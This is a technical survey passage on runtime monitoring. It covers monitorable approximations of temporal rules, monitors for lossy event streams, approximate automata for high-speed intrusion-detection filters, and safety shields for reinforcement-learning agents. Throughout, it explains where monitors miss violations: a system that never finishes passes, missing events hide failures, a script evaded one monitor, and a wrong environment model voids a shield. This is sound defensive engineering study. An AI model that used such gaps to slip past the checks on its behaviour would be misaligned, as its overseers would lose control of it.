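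Joining two rules with "and" can also make monitoring harder. Amjad and colleagues take the rules "b recurs forever, or the second event is a" and "b recurs forever, or the second event is not a". A monitor can confirm either of them on some traces after two events. Together they require b to recur forever, which no finite trace can confirm or rule out. Persistently informative rules don't have this problem, since any finite combination of them with "and", "or" and "not" is persistently informative too.

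### The strongest monitorable consequence

A monitor that can't catch every violation of a rule can still enforce a weaker rule that follows from it. In *The best a monitor can do*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2021) define the strongest monitorable consequence of a rule P as the strictest rule Q such that everything that satisfies P also satisfies Q, and some sound monitor rejects every violation of Q. Q is therefore the tightest liberal approximation of P that a monitor can enforce. They prove that a sound and complete monitor for Q rejects everything that any sound monitor for P could reject.

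Their theorem concerns rules about whole systems, which can behave differently from run to run. For single runs, Amjad and colleagues define the same thing, called the safety closure of P, as the smallest safety property that contains P.

For the failure-and-success rule, the strongest monitorable consequence is G ¬f, "failure never occurs". It follows from the rule, and its monitor rejects a trace at the first failure. No monitorable consequence Q is stricter, because every trace without a failure satisfies Q. Suppose some trace t without a failure violated Q. A monitor for Q would then reject t after some finite prefix p. Since p contains no failure, the trace "p, s, r, r, r, …" satisfies the original rule and therefore Q. The monitor would reject that trace too, so it would not be sound.

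The compiled rule loses the requirement to succeed, so a system that avoids failure by never finishing anything passes the monitor. Amjad and colleagues re-prove a classic theorem that explains this loss: every rule is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A liveness property is a rule that no finite trace can refute. Here the safety property is G ¬f and the liveness property is F s.

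However, deleting every "eventually" from a rule doesn't always give the tightest bound. Suppose that success requires an earlier approval, that no approval may follow a refusal, and that success must eventually occur. If a refusal comes before any approval, the system can no longer satisfy all three conditions, so a monitor can raise an alarm at the refusal. Without the last condition, the refusal violates nothing, so the monitor raises no alarm.

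The procedure of Aceto and colleagues avoids this mistake by first rewriting the formula and removing the parts that nothing can satisfy. It then replaces each claim that the system can do something with "true", because a monitor can't refute such a claim from a single run. It also drops any requirement that a wait end. Finally, it removes the "or" between claims about the system's future. For example, it replaces "nothing goes wrong after a first event a, or nothing goes wrong after a first event b" with "true", because a run has only one first event and so can't violate both halves. The size of the resulting formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the original. The same bound applies to compiling an LTL rule into a deterministic finite automaton that recognises its violations.

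Knowledge about the system can make the bound tighter. In one example, two components each open, write and close, and the rule says that component 1 must never write immediately after closing. The monitor observes "close 1, write 2, write 1", which doesn't break the rule. But if the operators know that the components run independently, they know the system could also have produced "close 1, write 1, write 2", which does. The monitor can therefore report that the system violates the rule, although this run did not. Compiling the rule together with the knowledge that the components are independent produces a monitor that makes this inference.

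### Confirming that a run is allowed

Amjad and colleagues call the corresponding approximation from below the guarantee kernel. It is the largest part of P that a monitor can confirm from finite traces. For "success comes before any failure, or recoveries never stop", the kernel is "success comes before any failure". For the failure-and-success rule, the kernel is empty, so a monitor that approved only runs it had confirmed would never approve any run.

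Operators who need a conservative form can set a deadline instead, such as "failure never occurs, and success occurs within the first 100 events". This is a safety property, and every endless run that satisfies it also satisfies the original rule. Its false refusals are the runs that first succeed at event 101 or later. Any later deadline would allow more of these runs, so there is no best deadline. A rule that allowed every run allowed under at least one deadline would be the original rule.

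### Runs that come to an end

Many tasks finish, and a monitor that knows when a task is over can decide the rule then. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) studies rules about finite runs and uses four verdicts instead of "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown". A verdict is "current" if it would hold if the run stopped now but could change if the run continued, and "permanent" if no continuation can change it. Such a monitor gives the following verdicts on the failure-and-success rule.

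| Trace so far | Final verdict if the run may go on forever | Verdict for finite runs |
|---|---|---|
| r | none | currently violated |
| r, s | none | currently satisfied |
| r, s, r | none | currently satisfied |
| r, s, f | violated | permanently violated |

With these four verdicts, every LTL rule about finite runs is monitorable. If the verdict is "currently violated" when the task ends, the run never succeeded, which the monitor for G ¬f would not detect. That verdict is a poor reason to intervene earlier, because every successful run has it until the first success. For systems without a natural end, such as servers, Amjad and colleagues argue for still modeling runs as infinite traces, since only the observation is finite.

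Winkler and colleagues call their monitoring "anticipatory" because it considers every possible continuation, as a shield does before it allows an action. One of their rules requires a number x to keep growing and to equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, x could reach 2 only by shrinking, so the rule is permanently violated. An automaton that treats "x is growing" and "x equals 2" as unrelated facts would report only that the rule is currently violated. For rules with arithmetic, no algorithm can find the correct verdict in every case.

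The usual way to build an anticipatory monitor is to compile the rule into an automaton beforehand, which can take doubly exponential time. Winkler and colleagues also test progression, which rewrites the rule after each event of the run into whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy. After a success, for example, (G ¬f) ∧ (F s) becomes G ¬f. The monitor then tests whether the remaining rule can still be satisfied and whether it can still be broken.

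On rules without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more benchmarks than the automata, which ran out of time on large formulas. Where both methods worked, the automata were about twice as fast. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automata alone. Compiling everything in advance can therefore be the wrong choice for large rules, although progression runs slow tests when an action may be waiting. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression finds every justified verdict if it can recognise each remaining rule that is always true or always false. A faster test that recognises only some of these rules can delay or miss verdicts, but does not produce wrong ones.

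### Too little memory

A monitor for G ¬f needs only one bit of memory, but rules about quantities can need much more. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) considers a server that receives requests and acknowledges them, and a monitor that reports the longest response time so far. The monitor can do this exactly with two counters, the first holding the maximum and the second timing the current request. If the second counter reaches the maximum, the monitor continues timing the request in the first counter and resets the second.

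With two types of request that can be open at the same time, an exact monitor needs four counters. Henzinger and Saraç describe what a monitor can do with fewer:

- With three counters, it stores both maxima and has one timer left. When requests of both types are open, it times only type 1, so its maximum for type 2 may be too low.
- With two counters, it keeps one number as a lower bound for both maxima. It raises this number only after it has seen sufficiently long responses of both types, one after the other.

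Suppose a rule limits every response to 100 steps. A monitor that compares these low estimates with the limit is a liberal approximation of the rule. Its alarms are all correct, but with three counters it can miss a slow response of type 2 that overlaps with a request of type 1.

Another way to save memory produces estimates that are too high. If a server handles four types of request but only one request at a time, five counters are enough for exact monitoring. With only three counters, the monitor can store one shared maximum for types 1 and 2 and another for types 3 and 4. If the limit is 100 steps for type 1 and 200 for type 2, a type 2 response of 150 steps makes type 1 appear to break its limit, so this monitor is conservative.

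Henzinger and Saraç construct a property that involves infinitely many separate counts. Every added counter allows a more precise monitor, but no finite number of counters is enough to measure the property exactly.

A monitor cannot fully check limits on some quantities, even with unlimited memory. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) compares the maximum response time with the long-run average. One response time above 10 permanently refutes "the maximum is at most 10", but no finite trace can refute "the average is at most 10", because enough fast responses later can always bring the average back down. Operators who want to detect violations during the run should therefore limit the maximum, or the average over a fixed number of requests.

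### Missing events

A monitor may also miss part of the trace because a network drops messages or operators skip events to save time. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) describes how to build monitors that raise no false alarms despite such losses. Its example is a program that steps through a collection of items. The program creates an iterator (c), fetches the next item (n) and may update the collection (u). Fetching an item after an update is a violation.

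Suppose the monitor receives "c, two missing events, u, n", and knows that each missing event was a fetch or an update. It keeps track of every state that the program could be in:

| Event | Possible states |
|---|---|
| c | no update yet |
| missing | no update yet, updated |
| missing | no update yet, updated, violation |
| u | updated, violation |
| n | violation |

The monitor raises an alarm only when "violation" is the only state left. It can do so here without knowing the missing events, because every possible version of the trace ends with a fetch after an update. If the last event were another update, "updated" would remain possible and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that no other monitor without false alarms catches more violations from the same incomplete trace. They call such a monitor "complete", while Aceto and colleagues would call its alarms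 "sound".

The same list of states can also be used to build a conservative monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as "violation" is possible. In the example, it would raise the alarm at the second missing event, before a violation was proven.

How much a gap matters depends on the rule. In the iterator example, later events can prove a violation whatever the gap contained. Under G ¬f, a missing event could be a failure that nothing later in the trace would reveal. The liberal monitor would never detect that failure, while the conservative one has to raise an alarm at every gap that could contain one. Both monitors also need information about where events may be missing. The archive script that got past Li and colleagues' monitor left no visible gap, so a conservative monitor could have caught it only by treating every script as a possible gap.

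## Attack patterns simplified to fit network hardware

An exact monitor for a rule can be too large for the machine that has to run it. Snort, a popular open-source intrusion detection system, checks the contents of network packets against regular expressions, text patterns that describe known attacks. Internet providers would like to do this on backbone links, which carry 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more. Češka, Havlena and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate reduction of finite automata for high-speed network intrusion detection*, put the limit of software matching at about 1 Gbps. Software has improved since then. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperflex*, report 8.89 Gbps on an ordinary processor, which is still less than a tenth of the traffic on such a link.

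Češka and colleagues therefore put a filter in front of the software. It runs on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The filter flags suspicious packets for full inspection and lets the rest through.

The filter could use at most 15,000 of the chip's look-up tables (LUTs), which are small blocks of logic. One copy of the matching circuit reads 32 bits at a time, 200 million times a second, or 6.4 Gbps. A 100 Gbps link needs 16 copies, so each can use at most 937 LUTs. At 400 Gbps, the limit is 238 LUTs per copy. The circuit for one set of Snort patterns, http-backdoor, takes 2,266 LUTs, so only six copies fit. Together they handle 38.4 Gbps.

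### Finite automata and exact reduction

The matching circuit implements a finite automaton, which reads a packet one character at a time and moves between states. For example, an automaton that matches packets beginning with "bad" or "bug" has six states, named after the characters read so far: start, b, ba, bad, bu and bug. The character "b" leads from start to b, then "a" leads to ba and "u" to bu, and so on. The states bad and bug are accepting, and both loop on every character, so the rest of the packet doesn't affect the result. If a state has no transition for the next character, the automaton rejects the packet.

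Here "accept" means that the packet matches an attack pattern. The specification's allowed set consists of the packets that the automaton rejects.

A nondeterministic automaton can be in several states at once. For example, to find "bad" anywhere in a packet, it can start a new match at every "b" while earlier matches continue. Nondeterministic automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones, which are in one state at a time. An ordinary processor has to update the active states one after another, but an FPGA updates them all at once.

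Engineers would ideally replace the automaton with the smallest one that accepts the same packets. Finding it is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP. Faster methods merge states shown to be interchangeable, but do not always reach the minimum. Češka and colleagues measured 2,266 LUTs for http-backdoor after applying the best available tool of this kind. Even the smallest equivalent automaton is often too large for the chip.

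Exact methods have improved too. Šedý and Holík (2024), in *Automata Size Reduction by Procedure Finding*, store similar parts of an automaton only once and use a small memory to record where to return afterwards. This removed up to 56% of the remaining states in Snort automata that the earlier tool had already reduced. Running the result at full speed would still require finding a suitable way to encode this memory on an FPGA.

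### Two ways to shrink the automaton

Češka and colleagues accept a small change in the set of packets that match. Their self-loop reduction selects some states and redirects every transition into them to a new accepting state that loops on every character. If it selects the state ba in the example, the filter flags every packet that begins with "ba". The state bad is now unreachable, so the reduction deletes it. The filter still flags "bad" and "bug", but it also flags "bank" and "basket".

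This reduction can't cause a missed attack, because the new automaton accepts every packet that the original accepts. If the original accepts a packet without entering a chosen state, the new automaton can follow the same path. If the original enters a chosen state on the way, the new automaton goes to the looping state instead and accepts the packet whatever follows. The filter is therefore conservative, and a false refusal only sends a harmless packet to full inspection.

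The pruning reduction deletes the chosen states. Without ba, the automaton can't reach bad either, so four states remain and the filter flags only packets that begin with "bug". This filter is liberal because it misses some matches, in this case every packet that begins with "bad". Everything it flags is a real match, since deleting states never creates a new path to acceptance.

### Measuring the error

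How much harm a reduction does depends on the traffic. Flagging everything that begins with "ba" is harmless if almost no packets do. Češka and colleagues define the error as the probability that the original automaton A and the reduced automaton A′ disagree about a packet:

d(A, A′) = Pr(L(A) △ L(A′))

L(A) is the set of packets that A accepts, and △ gives the packets in exactly one of the two sets. The probability comes from a model of the traffic.

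Suppose that 1% of packets begin with "ba" and 0.2% begin with "bad". The self-loop at ba then has an error of 0.8%, because it wrongly flags the packets that begin with "ba" but not "bad". Pruning ba has an error of 0.2%, although it misses every "bad" attack. The measure gives both kinds of error the same weight, and since attacks are rare, even a filter that flags nothing has a low error. It therefore makes sense to choose which kind of error to allow before comparing filters by this measure. Češka and colleagues concentrate on the self-loop reduction in their experiments because a filter of this kind may not be allowed to miss a malicious packet.

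The traffic model is itself an automaton, with a probability on each transition. It has to generalize beyond a sample of packets, because a model that only listed the sample would give probability zero to almost every packet the filter will process. Češka and colleagues tried a standard learning algorithm, but the resulting models lost the structure of the network protocols. Instead, an expert built an automaton by hand for the broad structure of HTTP, the protocol of the web. The team then set its probabilities by counting how often 34,191 real packets took each transition. The finished model has 52 states.

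### Choosing which states to collapse

The best choice of states is hard to find, so Češka and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

1. Label each state with the probability that a packet from the model reaches it.
2. Take the states in order, starting with the lowest label, and apply the self-loop reduction to each.
3. Stop when the automaton is small enough.

The labels get smaller along each pattern because fewer packets match its first ten characters than its first two. The algorithm therefore tends to cut off the ends of patterns, so the filter checks only their beginnings. Engineers can set a maximum error instead of a maximum size. The algorithm then goes through all the states and skips any that would push the error bound over the limit.

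The error bound is the sum of the chosen states' labels, leaving out states that have become unreachable. If the algorithm has chosen both ba and bad, only ba counts. The bound holds because the new filter can wrongly flag a packet only if the packet reaches a chosen state, and the probability of reaching at least one of several states is at most the sum of their probabilities. If 1% of packets reach ba and 0.5% reach bu, collapsing both causes an error of at most 1.5%. The true error is lower, because the sum includes packets that begin with "bad" or "bug", which the original automaton also flags. A more precise label subtracts these packets but takes longer to compute.

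The greedy choice is not guaranteed to be the best one. Češka and colleagues prove that deciding whether an automaton of a given size can stay within a given error is PSPACE-complete. The proof starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every string. It uses a traffic model that gives every string a positive probability, so that zero error means complete agreement. A quick check shows whether the automaton accepts the empty string and every single character. If it does, the remaining question is whether some one-state automaton has zero error. The only one-state automaton that accepts all those short strings accepts everything, so it has zero error exactly when the original accepts everything too. Restricting the search to self-loops or to pruning leaves the problem PSPACE-complete.

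Computing the labels is also hard in general, because it involves converting the automaton into a deterministic one that can be exponentially larger. Attack patterns make this easier, since each pattern forms a mostly separate branch and the program can handle the branches one at a time. Exact reduction beforehand can join the branches, so that they can no longer be handled separately. For the http-attacks set, computing the labels took 28.3 minutes after exact reduction and 1.5 minutes without it. For http-backdoor, the computation ran out of memory after exact reduction and took 19.9 minutes without it.

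### Results on real packets

Češka and colleagues compared the original and reduced automata on 242,468 real HTTP packets. The table shows some of the results. The second column gives the size before approximation, and the third gives the size after approximation and a final exact reduction.

| Pattern set | States before | States after | Error bound under the model | Real packets misclassified |
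|---|---|---|---|---|
| http-malicious | 98 | 49 | 0.0000087% | none |
| http-malicious | 98 | 36 | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| http-malicious | 98 | 26 | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| http-attacks | 112 | 37 | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| http-attacks | 112 | 24 | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| http-backdoor | 1,352 | 233 | 0.0000034% | 0.03% |
| http-backdoor | 1,352 | 111 | 0.12% | 6.3% |

The http-backdoor rows make the method look somewhat better than it is, because their 1,352 states were counted before any exact reduction, while the other two sets had already gone through one. Chip area gives a fairer comparison. The exactly reduced automaton takes 2,266 LUTs, the filter with 233 states takes 894, and the one with 111 states takes 579.

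Sixteen copies of the 233-state filter fit on the chip, which is enough for 100 Gbps. At 400 Gbps, the only http-backdoor filter that fits has eight states and flags almost every packet, so it is useless. For the http-malicious set, the exact automaton can handle up to 249.6 Gbps, and the 49-state filter, which uses 224 LUTs, reaches 400 Gbps without misclassifying any packet in the sample.

### Why a proved bound failed

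In four of the seven rows, the real error is higher than the proved bound. For the 111-state filter, the bound allows about 290 misclassified packets in a sample of this size, but there were about 15,300. For the 233-state filter, it allows far less than one, but there were about 70. These differences are too large to be due to chance in sampling.

The proof is correct, but it applies to packets drawn from the model. Češka and colleagues point out that the error under the model has no guaranteed relationship to the error on real traffic. They attribute the discrepancy to sets of packets whose probability the model gets wrong. A loose bound does not explain it, because the bound was almost the same as the exact error under the model where they could compute that error. A looser bound would also have been too high, not too low.

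A 52-state model probably underestimates how likely long, fixed phrases are. Suppose 5% of real packets contain the same 20-character header. A model with too few states to represent the phrase must treat each character as a separate random choice. Even if it gives each correct character a probability of one half, the whole phrase gets a probability of about one in a million. If the header matches the beginning of an attack pattern, the algorithm will classify that beginning as safe to flag, and the filter will flag 5% of the traffic. Some of the calculated bounds are as low as 10⁻⁵², too low for any sample of traffic to confirm.

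The self-loop filter accepts every packet that the original automaton accepts, so it never misses a match for Snort's patterns, even if the model is bad. A bad model can make the algorithm choose the wrong states and send too many harmless packets to the inspection software. An attack that matches none of Snort's patterns gets past both the original automaton and the filter.

Learned filters have no comparable guarantee. *FSNIC* (O'Cuill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion classifier that uses 846 LUTs and takes 6 nanoseconds to classify traffic from features collected over several packets. It may recognise attacks that no pattern describes, but because it learned from examples, there is no exact rule from which to prove that it errs in only one direction.

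### Full inspection behind the filter

The fallback check is software that compares each flagged packet with the full patterns, so the filter's errors add processing time but cause no false alarms. The share of flagged packets, u in the average-time formula, determines whether the software can keep up. If a 100 Gbps link carries only HTTP and flagged packets are of average size, an error of 0.03% sends about 30 Mbps of harmless traffic to the software. An error of 6.3% sends 6.3 Gbps, several times what Češka and colleagues thought software could handle. Packets that really match add to this load.

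The same arrangement is useful without special hardware. Hyperscan, Intel's pattern-matching software, has a "prefiltering mode" for patterns it can't match exactly. Intel's *Compiling Patterns* gives the example of a pattern for a word, then "again", then the same word. Hyperscan can't check that the two words are the same, so it may look for any word, then "again", then any word. Intel guarantees that the simpler pattern finds every true match, and expects the application to confirm each reported match with an exact matcher.

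A chip can also hold several filters of increasing precision. *Deep Packet Inspection in FPGAs via Approximate Nondeterministic Automata* (Češka, Havlena and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a 100 Gbps link and 10,000 LUTs. The exact automaton takes 1,000 LUTs, so the 16 copies needed for the full link don't fit. A rough version takes 200 LUTs and flags 20% of the traffic. Sixteen rough copies reduce the stream to 20 Gbps, which four exact copies can handle. Together they take 3,200 + 4,000 = 7,200 LUTs and produce the same output as the exact automaton alone.

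For this design, they replaced the hand-drawn model with a sample of a million packets and labelled each state with the number of packets that reach it. This took about 15 minutes for the largest automata, which have up to 12,809 states, while the earlier method could handle only about 1,300. They then deleted the states that few packets reach. They also call this "pruning", but here the last state before each deleted part becomes accepting, so the filter flags more packets and misses none. In the example, deleting state bad makes state ba accepting, so the filter flags everything that begins with "ba".

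Češka and colleagues also merge neighbouring states when almost exactly the same packets reach both. If nearly every packet that gets as far as "b" continues with "cd", the filter can accept any mixture of c's and d's there. Merging can't cause missed matches either, but the researchers have no bound on how many extra packets it flags, so they tested the filters on about 21 million packets collected over four days. For a larger set of backdoor patterns than in the earlier experiments, almost all the packets flagged by a filter with 35% of the original states were real matches.

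The chip in this study had about 737,000 LUTs available for matching. The table shows what the designs needed.

| Pattern set | Link speed | LUTs, exact automaton only | LUTs, several stages | Traffic left for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backdoor | 400 Gbps | 946,000 | 186,000 | real matches only |
| spyware | 200 Gbps | 10 million | 513,000 | real matches only |
| spyware | 400 Gbps | 20 million | 242,000 | under 4% |
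| l7-all | 100 Gbps | 1.8 million | 597,000 | 17% |

The last set, l7-all, describes ordinary network protocols and matches about 17% of all packets. No conservative filter can flag less than that, so early stages save little. Even the 4% of traffic that remains after filtering with the spyware patterns amounts to 16 Gbps, which Češka and colleagues describe as near the limit of what software could process.

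Operators have mostly stayed with software. Liu and colleagues write that hardware matchers are rarely deployed because they cost too much, have too little memory for large rule sets and need a redesign whenever the algorithm changes.

All these designs depend on most traffic being harmless. If every packet matched a pattern, no stage could remove any, and Češka and colleagues leave such floods to other defences. An attacker could also overload the software without sending any real matches. Packets that begin with "ba" would be enough against the small example filter, and error rates measured on ordinary traffic don't account for such attacks.

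## A shield computed from a safety game: the water tank

A monitor that controls a machine must judge an action by its possible consequences, so it needs a model of how the machine's surroundings respond. If this model is wrong, the monitor can miss violations, unlike the network filter with a bad traffic model.

Researchers call these monitors shields, and mostly use them on agents that learn by reinforcement. Such an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, which determines its action in each state, to collect more reward in the long run. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The agent doesn't know these probabilities at the start, so it has to try actions, including harmful ones. Designers can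 attach penalties to harmful actions, but the agent must usually incur a penalty to learn from it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that even a trained agent isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

### The tank and its rules

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, an agent decides whether the inlet valve is open or closed, trying to save heating energy. How energy use depends on the water level is unknown, so the agent has to learn. The facts that matter for safety are simpler. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out at all times. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

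As a temporal formula, the rules are:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

X means "one second later". The second line requires that if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it stays closed for two more seconds. The third line is the same rule for opening.

### From the formula to a game

Compilation first turns the formula into a safety automaton, which reads the trace and moves to an error state at the first violation. The automaton needs six ordinary states to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or at least three. It needs no state for the water level because it only checks that each reading is between 1 and 99 litres. This range leaves a one-litre margin at each end, so the automaton is already slightly stricter than the formula.

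The abstraction of the tank has 100 states, one for each one-litre band. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, and with the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1. The abstraction leaves out the heater and its energy use because the rules don't depend on them.

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two into a game between a controller, which sets the valve, and an environment, which picks the next water level from those the abstraction allows. The game has 6 × 100 = 600 states that record the valve's history and the water level, plus one for failure and one for any behaviour the abstraction rules out, for a total of 602. The controller wins if the game never reaches failure. It also wins if the water level changes in a way the abstraction rules out, since the shield only has to work for tanks that fit the abstraction.

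The winning region W is the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. A program finds it by working backwards from failure. Near the bottom of the tank, this goes as follows:

1. Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is between 1 and 2 litres. The valve has to stay closed for another second, in which the level may fall below 1. This state is losing.
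2. Suppose the valve has been closed for one second and the level is between 2 and 3 litres. The valve has to stay closed, and the game may move to the losing state just found. This state is losing too.
3. Suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds and the level is between 3 and 4 litres. Closing it may lead to the state in step 2, but leaving it open is safe. This state is winning, and only the action "close" is dangerous.

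The program stops when it finds no more losing states. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game. In the tank game, most states turn out to be winning. If g is the current state, l the level reading and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows action a, the shield permits the actions

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

At run time the shield only has to look up this set.

### The two thresholds

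For the tank, simple arithmetic gives the same answer as the game. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the level may rise by 2 litres per second. If x is the current level, opening is safe only if x + 3 × 2 ≤ 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the level may fall by 1 litre per second. Closing is safe only if x − 3 × 1 ≥ 1, so once the shield has made the agent refill a low tank, the valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres.

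Leaving the valve as it is commits the agent for only one second. An open valve can therefore stay open at water levels up to 97 litres, and a closed one can stay closed at levels down to 2 litres. The table shows what the shield permits once the valve has been in the same setting for three seconds. Before that, the agent must leave the valve as it is.

| Level in litres | If the valve is open | If the valve is closed |
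|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | stay open | open |
| 2 to 4 | stay open | open or stay closed |
| 4 to 93 | stay open or close | open or stay closed |
| 93 to 97 | stay open or close | stay closed |
| 97 to 99 | close | stay closed |

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve is closed, and someone is drawing 1 litre a second. If the inflow were also 1 litre a second, the agent could open the valve for three seconds and the level would stay at 95. The shield forbids this anyway, because with an inflow of 2 litres a second and no outflow the level would reach 101. This false refusal is unavoidable because the flows over the next three seconds are not known in advance.

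### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct: the agent never breaks the rules and always has at least one permitted action. From every state in the winning region, whatever the next level reading, some valve setting keeps the game in the region. The shield permits only such settings, so the game never leaves the region. In general monitoring terms, the shield is a conservative approximation and sound for approvals.

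They also prove that the shield interferes minimally, meaning that it blocks an action only if every correct shield would have to. Suppose the shield blocks opening the valve at 95 litres. This means that if the valve were opened, the environment player could force a violation using only moves in the abstraction. A tank that picks at random among all those moves could produce the same violation. Because the rules are a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many moves, so it has a positive probability in this tank whatever the agent does next. A shield that permitted the action would therefore fail in this tank, and a designer who knows only the abstraction can't rule this tank out.

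Both proofs therefore depend on the abstraction. Correctness fails if the real tank can do something that the abstraction leaves out. If the abstraction includes behaviour that the real tank never shows, minimal interference still holds, but the shield may block actions that are safe in practice. For example, if operators measured the inflow and found that it never exceeded 1 litre a second, the threshold for opening would rise to 99 − 3 × 1 = 96 litres. A new shield would then permit the action at 95 litres, which the old shield blocked even though it was minimally interfering for its own abstraction. If the abstraction includes too much of this extra behaviour, no state is winning and no shield exists.

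Designers tend to model the environment pessimistically because leaving out a possible event is dangerous. *RECREG* (2026) argues that this restricts such shields to well-known environments or simple rules. The game also treats unlikely events the same as likely ones, whereas shields that tolerate some risk do not.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both use the same winning region. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the preemptive shield offers only "stay closed", while the post-posed shield changes "open" to "stay closed".

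The preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-posed shield works with any agent, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. During training, however, it blurs the connection between actions and rewards. If the agent chose "open", the valve stayed closed and a reward arrived, the learning algorithm has to credit the reward to something. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

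- The algorithm can penalise the refused action. The agent then learns to avoid it, though without any guarantee.
- It can credit the refused action with the reward. The agent may then keep choosing unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. The overview recommends crediting the action that the shield actually carried out.

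The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. This follows the agent's ranking more closely than an arbitrary safe replacement would.

A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy keeps that guarantee under shielding, as long as the agent also observes the shield's state. In the tank, the agent must know how long the valve has held its setting. The guarantee then applies because the tank and the shield together form another Markov decision process. The shield must also stay fixed during learning, which matters for the adaptive shields below.

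Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Follow the STARs* that an agent trained behind a preemptive shield needs a new policy whenever the rules change, whereas operators can often recompute a post-posed shield and keep the agent. Their post-posed shield adapts at run time to new rules and to actuators that stop working. It also steers the agent towards recurring goals, such as visiting a charging station, which the strongest monitorable consequence of a rule leaves out. Operators can strengthen this steering when the battery is low and weaken it when there is no hurry.

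### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | no violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | no violations, faster learning |
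| Simulated car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds | no crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | not reported | no violations, similar scores |
| Water tank | the rules above | under 1 second | best policy found much sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, a large penalty for unsafe actions kept the unshielded robot from reaching the maximum reward.

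The shielded robot learned faster on the grids partly because, whenever it chose an unsafe action, the algorithm updated its estimates for at least two actions instead of one, and for up to four if the robot had submitted a ranking of three. On the larger grid, only the version with a ranking of three and no penalties found the best path, while the other shielded versions learned a worse one.

The grid abstractions were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read depth and oxygen directly from the game simulator, so a violation would have meant a programming error. We therefore can't infer from the lack of violations how often a handmade abstraction of a real machine is wrong. The researchers also didn't count false refusals, so the only evidence about permissiveness is that the shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the others.

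The short computing times are also weak evidence about larger systems. Two such tanks under a joint rule would need about 600 × 600 = 360,000 game states, and three would need 216 million. Leaving out irrelevant features reduces the number of states. According to the overview, the best methods handle environments with billions of states, but realistic applications may need far more.

### When the abstraction is wrong

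Suppose the valve wears out and lets in 3 litres a second. The agent opens it at 93 litres, which the shield permits. If nothing flows out, the level is 96 after one second, 99 after two and 102 after three. The error is visible after the first second, because the abstraction allows at most 95. By then it is too late to keep all the rules, because closing the valve breaks the three-second rule and leaving it open makes the tank overflow.

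After such a surprise, the shield as constructed gives no protection. The game has moved to the state for behaviour that the abstraction rules out. That state counts as won, so the shield permits every action from there. A practical system should treat this as an alarm and switch to a fallback. The overview suggests either taking a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available.

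In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) go further by repairing the specification while the system runs. Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must be off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules require the pump to be both on and off, so no action is safe.

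Their system keeps its assumptions about the environment as explicit formulas and checks each one during operation. When an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption until it fits what has happened. It then tests whether a controller could still satisfy all the rules. If not, it weakens the rules as well, and computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

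Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and then tested them in one where it could fail.

| Controller | Test episodes that satisfied the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield for both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules, no learning | 100% | −1,018 |

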